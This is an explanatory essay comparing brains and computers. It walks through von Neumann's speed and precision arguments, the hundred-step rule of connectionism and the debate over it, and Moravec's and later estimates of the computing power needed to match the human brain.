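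### Ten thousand times more work per litre

Von Neumann then divides the advantage in size by the disadvantage in speed:

100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000

Von Neumann estimates that, for the same volume or power, neurons can perform about 10,000 times as many actions in a given time as electronic parts, a ratio he calls a "figure of merit". A litre of brain with ten billion neurons, each acting once every 15 ms, could perform about 670 billion actions a second. A litre of transistor machinery held between 10 and 100 transistors, each acting a million times a second, for a total of 10 million to 100 million actions a second.

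Von Neumann's division combines the speed of the fastest parts with the largest disadvantage in size and power, but transistors, which he expected to become the fastest parts, also used the least power. The table lists each component's figures together.

| Component | Power | Time per action | Energy per action, relative to a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 billionth of a watt | 15 ms | 1 |
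| Tube | 5 to 10 watts | 1 microsecond | 330,000 to 670,000 |
| Transistor | 0.1 watts | 1 microsecond | 6,700 |
| Faster transistor | 0.1 watts | 0.1 microseconds | 670 |

The vacuum tube is nearly as inefficient as von Neumann had calculated in 1948, when he put the gap between tube and neuron at a factor of a million. Most of the improvement comes from replacing tubes with transistors, as he had expected. In lectures he gave in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he calculated that a tube uses 200,000 times as much energy per action as a neuron and predicted that "amplifying crystals" would reduce the ratio to about 10,000.

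The table is based on a neuron working at its maximum rate, but the brain's 10 watts is the power it uses during ordinary activity, which is much lower. In 1949 von Neumann had used average rates of ten pulses a second for a neuron and 100,000 actions a second for a tube. With those rates and the power figures from his book, a transistor uses 10,000 times as much energy per action as a neuron, so his figure of merit still holds. At one pulse a second, which is closer to recent estimates for the cortex, the figure falls to 1,000.

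In 1949 he also calculated the least energy physics allows for a single yes-or-no decision at about room temperature. A neuron uses about 100 billion times that much. He could not explain the gap but suspected it had something to do with reliability.

### From slow elements to a parallel brain

Von Neumann concluded from the same figures that small, slow elements favour a system with many of them, while large, fast elements favour a system with few. He therefore expected an efficient brain to take in and process as many items as possible at once, and an efficient computer to do one thing, or at least fewer things, at a time.

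Von Neumann based this conclusion on the slowness of neurons, their large number, and the assumption that the brain uses them efficiently. A brain of slow neurons could in principle do everything in sequence and take a very long time, but using ten billion neurons one after another would waste nearly all of them. His inference about computers also depended on fast parts remaining bulky and using a lot of power. He presented all these conclusions as provisional.

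Measured firing rates support him on the brain. If each of his ten billion neurons fires once a second, and a pulse lasts about a millisecond, as he says, then ten million neurons are in the middle of a pulse at any moment. The activity is therefore massively parallel, even though almost all the neurons are silent.

His figures also allow a comparison of whole systems. He gives 3,000 to 30,000 active elements for a large computer. If all of them acted a million times a second, they would perform 3 billion to 30 billion actions a second, and the brain's limit of 670 billion would be only about 20 to 200 times higher. A serial computer cannot come near its limit, because most of its elements are idle at any given step. In 1949 von Neumann had calculated a similar factor of 200 and warned that it made the machine look better than it was, because the number of possible connections grows with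 the square of the number of elements, and some tasks are beyond any system below a certain size, however long it runs.

His figure of merit has another weakness, which he points out himself. It treats serial and parallel work as interchangeable, but when steps depend on one another, turning a serial procedure into a parallel one may be impossible or require a different method.

Going from parallel to serial operation usually requires more memory, because the machine has to store early results until later steps use them. In a network of a million cells where each cell's next state depends on its neighbours' present states, a million elements can update together, each holding its own state. A single processor has to store all the states in a separate memory and keep each old state until it has updated every cell that depends on it. Von Neumann therefore expected computers to need systematically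 more memory than brains. The extra memory is needed because the machine works in sequence, and speed is relevant only as the reason for building serial machines.

The prediction fits poorly with his estimate of the brain's memory. He assumed that each of ten billion nerve cells takes in 14 yes-or-no impressions a second and that nothing is truly forgotten. Over 60 years, or about two billion seconds, this adds up to 280 billion billion bits. Computers of the time stored between 100,000 and a million bits. He thought the excess was not unreasonable because the brain has more elements, but it had about a million times as many elements and, by this estimate, at least 280 trillion times as much memory.

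Von Neumann's memory estimate is almost certainly far too high. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objects in a foreword to the 2012 edition that people remember only a very small fraction of what they experience. Serial machines may still need more memory for intermediate results while brains hold more long-term memories, but von Neumann does not separate these two uses of memory.

### Two or three digits

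Computers of the 1950s typically calculated with ten or twelve decimal digits, although engineers rarely knew their data to more than three or four. Von Neumann explains that the machines needed the extra digits because results lose accuracy over a long calculation.

Small random errors do relatively little harm because they partly cancel. After N operations, the total error is only about √N times the error of one operation. An error of one part in a trillion would need a billion billion operations to grow to one part in a thousand. Von Neumann's extreme case, a computer that spends 48 hours on one problem at 20 microseconds per operation, performs only about ten billion.

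The greater danger is that later operations magnify the errors of earlier ones. If each step enlarges the error by 5 per cent, then 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold, turning an error of one part in a trillion into one part in a thousand.

By this reasoning the brain should need ten or twelve digits too, since it also controls complicated quantities such as the body's temperature and blood pressure. But nerve fibres represent a quantity by how often they send pulses, and von Neumann judged that this method allows only two or three digits. He wrote that the conclusion was worth working out because of its "absolute implausibility". Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, reads the remark as an admission that viewing the brain as a computer leads to a kind of worthwhile nonsense. But the implausibility has a more specific role in the argument, because if long calculations need high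 precision and the brain doesn't have it, the brain cannot be relying on such calculations.

Slow neurons are only part of the reason for the low precision. Von Neumann notes that a machine that represents numbers by the density of pulses needs about 100 pulses for a precision of one per cent. A fibre that sends 200 pulses a second needs half a second for that, and one that sends 50 needs two seconds. A third digit of precision would take even the faster fibre five seconds. Neurons a thousand times faster would send the same pulses in a thousandth of the time.

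The other part is the code. Slow neurons could transmit precise numbers if they used a binary code. Forty binary digits are enough for a twelve-digit decimal number, and forty axons could transmit them all in one step, with a pulse for each 1 and silence for each 0. A hundred fibres carrying the same quantity could also supply a hundred pulses in the time one fibre takes to supply one. Von Neumann points out that a nerve contains many fibres and suggests that relationships between their pulse trains may also carry information.

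The frequency code is less vulnerable to errors than digital notation, which may explain why brains use it. Losing a single pulse from a number written in digits can turn it into nonsense, whereas losing one from a train of a hundred changes the message by one per cent. Von Neumann describes this as giving up arithmetical precision for logical reliability.

### Short chains of steps

Von Neumann infers from the brain's low precision that its calculations have little logical depth. His example, in which errors grow by 5 per cent per step, gives an idea of the limit. At that rate, an error of one part in a hundred grows as large as the quantity itself after 94 steps, and an error of one part in a thousand after about 140.

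These numbers are not a firm limit. Von Neumann remarks that much of the art of computing is keeping errors from growing, and a brain might manage this too, for example by repeatedly correcting an estimate against sensory input. The limit also applies only to chains that pass on quantities, because a chain that passes on a yes or a no can discard small errors at every step.

His other evidence is the retina, which substantially reorganises the image using only three synapses in succession before sending it to the brain. This is a good example of useful work done in very few successive steps, but the retina is only the first stage of vision, and later stages add more.

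Some readers also credit von Neumann with an argument about time that isn't in the book. Kurzweil writes in his foreword that von Neumann compared how quickly people make decisions with how slowly neurons compute, and concluded that the brain cannot be using long sequential procedures. Kurzweil's example is a baseball fielder who decides in a fraction of a second where to throw. The reasoning is sound, but von Neumann never divides the duration of a mental act by the time a neuron takes for one step. That calculation became well known only in 1982.

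Von Neumann's figures would have allowed an estimate of how many steps neurons can take in sequence, but the result depends heavily on the neuron time used. In half a second, a chain of neurons can take 33 steps of 15 ms or more than 1,600 steps of 0.3 ms. The shorter time is the right one for a chain, unless the signal returns to cells that have not yet recovered. Von Neumann's preferred time of 15 ms therefore understates the number of sequential steps the brain can take by a factor of about fifty.

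Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reviewed this work in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958). He put the logical depth of some computer calculations at ten million steps or more. At a microsecond per step, a computer finishes ten million steps in ten seconds. A chain of neurons needs 50 minutes at 0.3 ms per step, or nearly two days at 15 ms, so a brain cannot use such a procedure to recognise a face or catch a ball.

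Shannon also attributes the difference in depth to the brain's problems being much less sequential than a computer's. If so, short chains would suit the brain's work even if its neurons were faster.

### The language of the brain

In the last pages of the book, von Neumann claims that the brain does not work in the language of mathematics as people know it. He points out that languages such as Greek and Sanskrit are products of history, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that logic and mathematics are too, and that they could take other forms. He concludes that the brain's system must be one of these other forms, because it works with less precision and less depth than ordinary mathematics requires.

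To explain how people can nevertheless do ordinary mathematics, von Neumann compares it to what he calls a short code, a set of instructions that lets one computer imitate another by translating the other machine's orders into its own. The code is "short" because programmers used it to write briefer programs for an imaginary, more convenient machine. He suggests that mathematics may be a secondary language of this kind, built on the primary language of the nervous system.

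The speed figures do little to support this claim. A computer with much slower parts would use the same logic and arithmetic but take longer. The support comes from the evidence on precision and depth, which shows only that the brain's internal procedures differ from the numerical methods of computers. It does not establish that those procedures amount to a different logic. The McCulloch and Pitts networks, for instance, perform ordinary logical operations with very few steps in sequence.

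The distinction between two levels is more persuasive. A person with a pencil can multiply two twelve-digit numbers exactly by working step by step for several minutes, although no nerve fibre transmits a quantity to twelve digits. Written symbols provide the precision and memory that the frequency code lacks. The limits of the brain's primary processes therefore do not apply to everything a person can work out given enough time.

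### More than a switch

All these ratios count a neuron as one switching element, an assumption von Neumann had doubts about. He calls the nervous system "prima facie" digital. In his 1948 lecture, he adopted the all-or-none neuron as a working hypothesis and defended it by pointing out that relays and tubes are not pure switches either. They respond continuously under many conditions and act as switches only because engineers operate them suitably. By 1949 he conceded that nerve cells do not usually run in an all-or-none manner, since their firing rate varies continuously with fatigue and recovery.

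Von Neumann notes that many neurons have hundreds of synapses, far more than a simple "and" or "or" needs. The simplest rule for such a cell is a threshold, a minimum number of pulses that must arrive together. He thought the real rule might also depend on where on the cell the pulses arrive. "Together" is imprecise, because pulses add up if they arrive within a short interval, and their effect fades gradually after that. Some optic nerve fibres respond only to changes in brightness.

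Some processes also take place outside the pulses. A nerve may cause a gland to release a chemical, which spreads through the body and eventually sets off pulses in other nerves. Such a loop goes from digital pulses to continuously varying, or analog, quantities and back.

Von Neumann left open whether these complications matter for how the brain works. If they do, he writes, the right unit to count may be the synapse, and counting synapses would multiply the number of active elements by 10 to 100. His figure of merit would then rise from 10,000 to between 100,000 and a million. The speed ratio would not change, so the case for a highly parallel brain would be stronger.

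The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland go further in a foreword to the 2000 edition, calling the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain*, a blog essay, objects that this is more their view than von Neumann's. The objection is fair on speed, because his argument for parallel operation does not require analog elements. But the Churchlands' reading has some basis in the book, because he believed that nerves transmit numbers by pulse frequency, which he classed as a mixture of digital and analog.

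The Churchlands also extend von Neumann's comparison to an electronic copy of the brain. They count 100 trillion synapses, each active 100 times a second, and so credit the brain with 10 million billion operations a second, against a billion for a desktop computer of 2000. They then propose copying the brain synapse for synapse, and estimate that the copy would run about a million times faster because its parts are electronic, and so would have a year's thoughts in about thirty seconds.

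That speed-up requires a separate circuit for every synapse, with all 100 trillion working at once. The desktop computer performing the same operations by itself would run ten million times slower than the brain.

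## The hundred-step argument of 1982

Von Neumann inferred from the brain's low precision that it works in short chains of steps. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, of the University of Rochester, reached a similar conclusion from timing alone in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, published in the journal *Cognitive Science*. They divided the duration of a mental act by the time a neuron takes for one step and got about a hundred steps.

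They were arguing for connectionism, the view that intelligence comes from many simple units working at once, with most of the knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections between them. Most AI programs of the time followed instructions one at a time. The article helped name the movement, and the calculation became one of its standard arguments.

### Half a second, a hundred steps

A neuron's basic step takes a few milliseconds, and a person can recognise or respond to something in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore completes such a task in about a hundred successive steps, while AI programs of the time took millions.

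Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give two examples. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. If "a few milliseconds" means five, then

500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100

Feldman and his co-workers called this the hundred-step rule. McClelland (1989) credits the estimate to a 1981 paper by Feldman, and gives hundreds of thousands of steps for sequential programs rather than millions. The difference hardly matters, because even 100,000 steps of 5 ms would take more than eight minutes.

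### A limit on successive steps

The rule limits the number of steps in sequence but barely limits the total amount of work. Feldman put the brain at 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. If they fire once a second on average, they send 50 billion impulses in half a second, which deliver 500 trillion signals to other cells. A hundred steps in the brain can therefore involve far more work than the millions of steps in an AI program.

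This makes the comparison between a hundred and a million uneven. The hundred is the number of successive steps, while the millions are all the operations of a machine that had to do them one at a time. On parallel hardware, some of the AI programs might have needed far fewer successive steps, as summing 1,024 numbers does. The rule shows that the brain does not run these programs one instruction at a time, but it does not show whether a parallel version would fit within a hundred steps.

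*Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) argues against the conventional computer as a model of the brain. In such a computer, almost all the hardware is memory that sits idle until a processor fetches something from it. If recognising a face meant comparing it with 10,000 remembered faces in turn, at one neural step per face, it would take 50 seconds. Feldman concluded that the brain must encode its knowledge more directly, so that stored knowledge can act without waiting for a central processor to read it.

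He also argued that neurons can send each other very little information in the time available. He estimated that at 100 impulses a second, one neuron can send another about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. Counting the possible messages supports this estimate, because a neuron can send anything from 0 to 30 impulses in 300 ms, which makes 31 messages, or about five bits. A neuron therefore cannot send a complex description to its neighbour, and the connections have to carry most of the information.

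Working in parallel is also limited by the number of neurons. Each eye sends the brain about a million fibres. With one unit for every possible line between two points on the retina, the brain could check all the lines at once, in very few steps. This is impossible because it would take a million times a million units, or a trillion, which is ten times the number of neurons in the brain.

Feldman and colleagues use the Necker cube to show how a network can get by with few steps. This line drawing of a transparent cube can be seen as a solid in two ways, with either of two corners nearest the viewer, and people who keep looking at it see it flip between them in less than a second. The flip changes many judgements at once, such as which corners are closer and which way each one points. Their network has 26 units, each standing for one judgement, and 138 links, through which each unit supports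 the judgements that agree with it and inhibits its rival. No program has to check the corners one by one, because all the units keep adding up their inputs until one consistent set is fully active and the other is silent.

The same report says that electronic switches are a million times as fast as neural ones, but argues that designers of artificial networks still cannot ignore the brain's constraints, because connections are the harder problem. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an output on a conventional chip of 1987 rarely fed as many as six, and the chip's faster switching does not make up for the difference.

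### Does the rule count against symbols?

The best-known reply came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defends what they call the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on symbols with an internal structure, much like sentences. Their main argument is about the structure of thought rather than speed. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. On the Classical view, this is because both thoughts are built from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that connectionism offers no such explanation.

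Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the hundred-step rule concerns only how neurons implement a mind. They write that it excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains and electronic computers implement their cognitive architecture in the same way. They compare the brain with the VAX, a popular computer of the time that ran mostly serial programs, even though every cycle involved electrical activity across almost the whole machine. Parallel activity in the hardware therefore does not show that the process running on it is parallel. They add that the Classical view allows many symbolic processes to run at once, and that engineers had already built parallel computers for such work.

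They are right that the rule does not refute symbolic theories of mind, but distinguishing a mind from its implementation does not remove the limit. A VAX could run a serial program with a million steps because each step was very short. If each of a million steps depends on the last, neurons must also take them in order, and no neural implementation can finish them in half a second.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argue that the hundred-step rule does exclude some algorithms, contrary to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that it "excludes nothing". Their example is a deliberately bad method of addition, which takes 1 from the second number and adds it to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way takes a million steps, but most people can do the sum in less than a second.

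The example also supports the Classical side. The method children learn at school adds the same numbers column by column, with a few operations for each of the seven columns. It manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and it could fit into a hundred steps. The limit therefore rules out only the slower of two Classical procedures.

Chater and Oaksford accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They argue that Classical theorists should show that their algorithms can run on neural hardware in the time available. This was a fair challenge in 1990, since those algorithms typically needed millions of machine operations, though a count of operations on a serial machine could not establish whether they would run fast enough on neural hardware.

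### What is one step?

Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted whether the firing of a neuron is the right event to count, because chemical processes in the dendrites run on many time scales and some might matter for thinking. They wrote that neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, whereas Feldman had said a few milliseconds. Their figure would make the limit stricter, since half a second allows only 25 steps at 20 ms each.

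The size of a step matters as much as its duration. A University of Hong Kong course page gives the example of printing a document, which takes the user one step, pressing a button, but takes the computer many, because it has to print each letter. A neuron that combines 10,000 inputs does in one step what a serial program does in about 10,000 additions. A chain of a hundred such neurons, even with no others working in parallel, would correspond to a million program steps. So part of the gap that Feldman and Ballard pointed to may come from comparing a neuron's large steps with a computer's small ones.

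In the earlier example, a person names a picture in 500 ms. The retina needs tens of milliseconds to turn light into impulses, because a cell has to chemically amplify the effect of each absorbed photon. If this takes 50 ms, and the command to speak takes another 50 ms to reach the speech muscles and move them, 400 ms are left for the brain.

| What counts as one step | Time | Steps in 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
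| Fastest chemical crossing of a synapse | 0.15 ms | 2,700 |
| Impulse to next cell's impulse, closely coupled cells | 1.41 ms | 280 |
| Feldman's "few milliseconds" | 5 ms | 80 |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn's "tens of milliseconds" | 20 ms | 20 |
| Five impulses from a cell firing 100 times a second | 50 ms | 8 |
| Slow inhibitory loop through a Martinotti cell | 100 ms | 4 |

The fifth row applies if the next cell must wait for several impulses to judge how fast the first is firing. The count then falls to eight, far below the limit Feldman proposed.

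Chater and Oaksford thought the rule would still restrict theories if the true number of steps were 10 or 100 times higher. Ten times is conceivable, but a hundred times, or 10,000 steps, is more than chemical synapses allow. Even if signals crossed every synapse at the fastest speed and each cell fired the instant a signal arrived, a chain would have fewer than 7,000 links in a full second.

The count could be higher if dendrites also perform steps of the computation. Each branch of a neuron might combine its inputs and pass on a result only above some threshold, and the cell body would then combine the branches' results. Each neuron would take two successive steps, and if both fit into the same 5 ms, the count would rise from 80 to 160. Feldman had already allowed that the basic unit might be part of a dendritic tree rather than a whole neuron.

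If the dendrites compute continuously, there are no separate steps to count. A simulation that updates a cell's voltage every 0.1 ms performs 4,000 updates in 400 ms, but this number depends on the precision the programmer chose, and the voltage hardly changes between updates. A better measure is the time a change in the input takes to make a useful difference to the output. For signals that pass between cells by impulses, this is still on the order of milliseconds.

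Stages of processing also overlap, because a neuron does not wait for the cells before it to finish. Suppose each stage takes 50 ms to produce its full result. If each stage starts only when the previous one has finished, eight stages fit into 400 ms. If each stage instead starts 10 ms after the previous one, using the first impulses to arrive, 36 fit. The later stages begin with incomplete information, and their output becomes more accurate as more arrives.

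In speech recognition, it is especially hard to say where one step ends. Hopfield and Brody (2000), in *What is a moment?*, simulated a network of simple neurons that recognises spoken monosyllables despite differences between speakers and some background noise. Its neurons respond within milliseconds, but the network has to combine information that arrives over the whole length of the sound.

Naming a picture therefore plausibly takes between a handful of steps and a few hundred. Feldman's round number could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still rule out a chain of a million neural steps.

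### Later uses of the rule

In 1989 McClelland presented the estimate as a reason to build parallel distributed processing models, which exploit the brain's parallelism. The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins later used it differently in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). A reader's forum post titled *100-Step rule* summarises Hawkins as arguing that no one could do such a large calculation in a hundred steps, so the brain must rely on memory. The reader objects that activity spreads. If each neuron sets off three others, 23 steps would reach over 90 billion cells, and with Feldman's 10,000 connections per neuron, three steps could in principle reach them all.

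A hundred steps are too few for a long serial calculation, but a parallel calculation can perform an enormous number of operations in that many steps. Hawkins may be right that the brain retrieves answers from memory, but the hundred-step rule is no evidence that it does so rather than computing them in parallel.

Neuroscientists have since measured recognition without waiting for a person to speak or move. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 ms each and asked whether each one contained an animal. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp began to differ between pictures with and without animals after about 150 ms. Subtracting the same 50 ms for the retina leaves 100 ms for the brain, or about 20 steps of 5 ms. This limit is stricter than Feldman's, although it applies to a simple yes-or-no judgement.

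AI researchers have built programs that recognise pictures in few successive stages. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, has eight trained layers and performs hundreds of millions of multiplications for each image. Each layer needs the output of the one before, but the sums within a layer are independent of one another. AlexNet shows that a network can sort photographs into a thousand categories with very few layers, though not that the brain uses the same method.

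*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) describes another limit on human speed. It estimates that behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. In the half second it takes to name a picture, that comes to 5 bits out of 500 million. The hundred-step rule cannot explain this, because it limits how long an answer takes, not how many answers the brain can work on at once. The slowness of individual neurons cannot explain it either, because on Feldman's estimate of five bits, one or two neurons could carry 10 bits a second. Two questions in the paper are why the brain needs billions of neurons for the task and why people can think about only one thing at a time.

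## Moravec's comparison of whole brains and whole computers

The hundred-step rule does not measure how much work a brain does in total. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford University and later at Carnegie Mellon, spent almost thirty years estimating that total. He asked how many instructions per second a computer would need to do everything a brain does, rather than how much faster a transistor is than a neuron.

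The question came from Moravec's work in the 1970s, when he was programming a vehicle to find its way around obstacles with a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he reported that the program needed several minutes to process each image. He concluded that computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing.

### A million PDP-10s

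Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, had calculated this gap in two ways, both using the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

He began with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and he took the eye to handle ten images of a million points each second. The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as picking out sharp changes in brightness. He therefore credited it with a thousand operations on every image, or 10,000 a second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for one such operation:

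10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

By this measure, human vision does the work of 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec reduced the figure to 100,000 because a program may not have to apply every operation to every part of every image.

His other calculation covered the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change once a millisecond:

40 billion × 1,000 = 40 trillion bits per second

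For the PDP-10, Moravec estimated how many different states a program could reach in a second, and got 8.5 million bits per second. The brain's figure is nearly 5 million times higher, a ratio he gave as "about a million".

The essay also shows that the speed of the elements alone is of little use in comparing a brain with a computer. Moravec considered a processor made of 100,000 devices that each switch in 100 nanoseconds. Each device is 10,000 times faster than one of his neurons, but the brain has 400,000 times as many elements, which gives it a 40-fold advantage. He attributed the rest of the gap, a factor of more than 100,000, largely to the computer's general-purpose design. Engineers could recover much of it by rewiring the same devices for each new task.

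Forty trillion is an upper limit because it assumes that every neuron is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each millisecond. Moravec's formula gives a lower value when one outcome is rare. A neuron that fires once a second on average produces about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, which would make the brain equivalent to about 50,000 PDP-10s.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In the 1980s Moravec based his comparison on what a piece of nervous tissue does, rather than on how often its cells can switch. He chose the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The calculation appeared in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) gives its best-known version.

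Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in light across the patch, which marks an edge, or a change over time, which marks motion. The retina does this about ten times a second:

1 million × 10 = 10 million detections per second

A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection:

10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

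That is 1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

So a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match the brain.

The 1988 version used the same billion instructions for the retina but a different scaling factor. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, explains that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, and picks 10,000 as a compromise. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembers this as scaling by neuron count, which would have given a result ten times lower. In a later passage quoted in *early retirement how soon*, he also scaled by mass, comparing a brain of 1,500 grams with 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina.

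Moravec underestimated the volume of the retina. He describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is on average about a quarter of a millimetre thick. With these dimensions, the brain is only about 5,500 times as large as the retina.

| Scaling from retina to brain | Factor | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
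| Number of neurons | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
| Volume, with the retina's actual size | 5,500 | 5.5 trillion |
| Compromise of 1988 | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Mass | 75,000 | 75 trillion |
| Volume, as in 1998 | 100,000 | 100 trillion |

Counting only the retina's processing layers, as in the calculation by mass, perhaps doubles the corrected figure, but it is still well below 100 trillion.

### How typical is the retina?

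The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange between Moravec and readers including the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because it is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He also preferred to scale by the number of neurons. He wrote that Moravec's result might therefore be 10 to 100 times too small, but his own neuron counts imply that it was too large by about that much.

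Moravec conceded that the retina is "untypical" and said he would have used another structure if he had known of convincing computer programs to compare it with. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two of half the size, so evolution should favour the most computation per volume. He thought his estimate might be too high, because light has to pass through the retina and evolution may therefore have packed an unusual amount of computation into a thin layer. It might also be too low, because tissue that need not be transparent may allow better designs.

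Moravec's argument from volume doesn't account for wiring. Bundles of long axons fill nearly half of the cerebral hemispheres, and they mainly carry signals rather than combine them. The retina has much less of this wiring, so scaling up from it by volume counts the brain's wiring as if it were processing circuitry.

Moravec may also have underestimated how much computation the retina does. Physiologists now distinguish more than 30 types of output cell in the mouse retina, some of which respond to specific patterns of movement. If the average output takes 1,000 instructions to reproduce instead of 100, the estimate for the whole brain rises tenfold.

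### Code in place of neurons

Dividing 100 trillion instructions per second by 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed impulses per second. He had in mind a very efficient program that would use a million instructions per second to reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. His program for the retina uses even fewer instructions per cell, ten per second for each of 100 million cells.

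Simulating cells in detail takes far more computation. A Physics Forums thread, also called *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* article by John Stevens. According to Stevens, a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate 10 ms of one retinal cell's activity. At three minutes, it would run 18,000 times slower than the cell. Stevens's figure is compatible with Moravec's because the Cray simulates the processes inside the cell, while Moravec's program calculates only the retina's output to the brain.

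Moravec's shortcut works only if programmers know what a group of neurons computes. They understood this fairly well for the retina but not for most of the cortex, so he was assuming that equally efficient programs exist for everything else the brain does.

Moravec checked his estimate against computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

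This is a weak check because nobody had measured that fraction. A fraction of one third would have supported an estimate ten times lower, and one three-thousandth would have supported an estimate a hundred times higher. Chess strength also depends heavily on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

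### Later estimates

In his comment, Sandberg made his own estimate by dividing the cortex into 100 million columns of neurons with 100 trillion links between them, each link carrying 100 impulses a second. At one instruction per impulse, the total is 10 million billion instructions per second, which the Churchlands also reached by counting synapses.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what emulating a whole brain would require. Their estimates rise steeply with the level of detail. A network of simplified spiking neurons takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a model of the currents in each part of every neuron takes about 10²².

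The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses cross the brain's synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each impulse gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also considered Moravec's method, which scales up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate, and an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10²¹ are needed.

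| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Judgement from several methods | 10¹⁵ probably enough |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Impulses between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation with simplified neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation with detailed neurons | 10²² |

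Moravec's 1998 figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's, which is a small difference for estimates of this kind. The much higher figures for emulation are estimates of the computation needed to copy a particular brain's cells, which may be far more than is needed to do the same tasks by another method.

### Equal throughput, equal speed of thought

A computer that matches the brain's throughput has no speed advantage when it imitates a brain. If it needs all of its 100 million MIPS to keep up, a thought that takes a person half a second also takes the computer half a second, even though its transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons. As with Turing's margin of safety, imitating many neurons uses up the extra speed. At Moravec's rate, a processor that executes a billion instructions a second can imitate a million neurons, so matching the brain takes 100,000 of them.

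A thousand of these computers have a thousand times the throughput of one and could run a thousand minds at normal speed. Running one mind a thousand times faster is harder, because the computers would have to share the work of every step of the simulation and exchange the results within a thousandth of the usual time.

Moravec had run into this problem in 1992, when he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He told Hanson that he arranged the work in half a dozen ways, but communication delays kept him to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on the ordinary workstation on his desk.

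Moravec also had a measure that comes closer to speed than MIPS alone, which was a computer's memory divided by its instruction rate. This gives roughly the time the computer takes to run through its memory once, or one second at one megabyte per MIPS. By Moravec's figures, the brain fits this ratio, with 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes of memory (100 trillion synapses at one byte each). A machine that went through the same memory in a millisecond would need a thousand times as many instructions per second.

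Moravec also predicted faster minds, but as a separate step from his comparison of brains and computers. In his 1978 article, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain piece by piece with a program. The patient can then think a thousand times faster by turning a control labelled "speed" from slow to fast. Moravec returned to the idea in 1989, adding that a month would then feel like a century and that boredom might become a problem.

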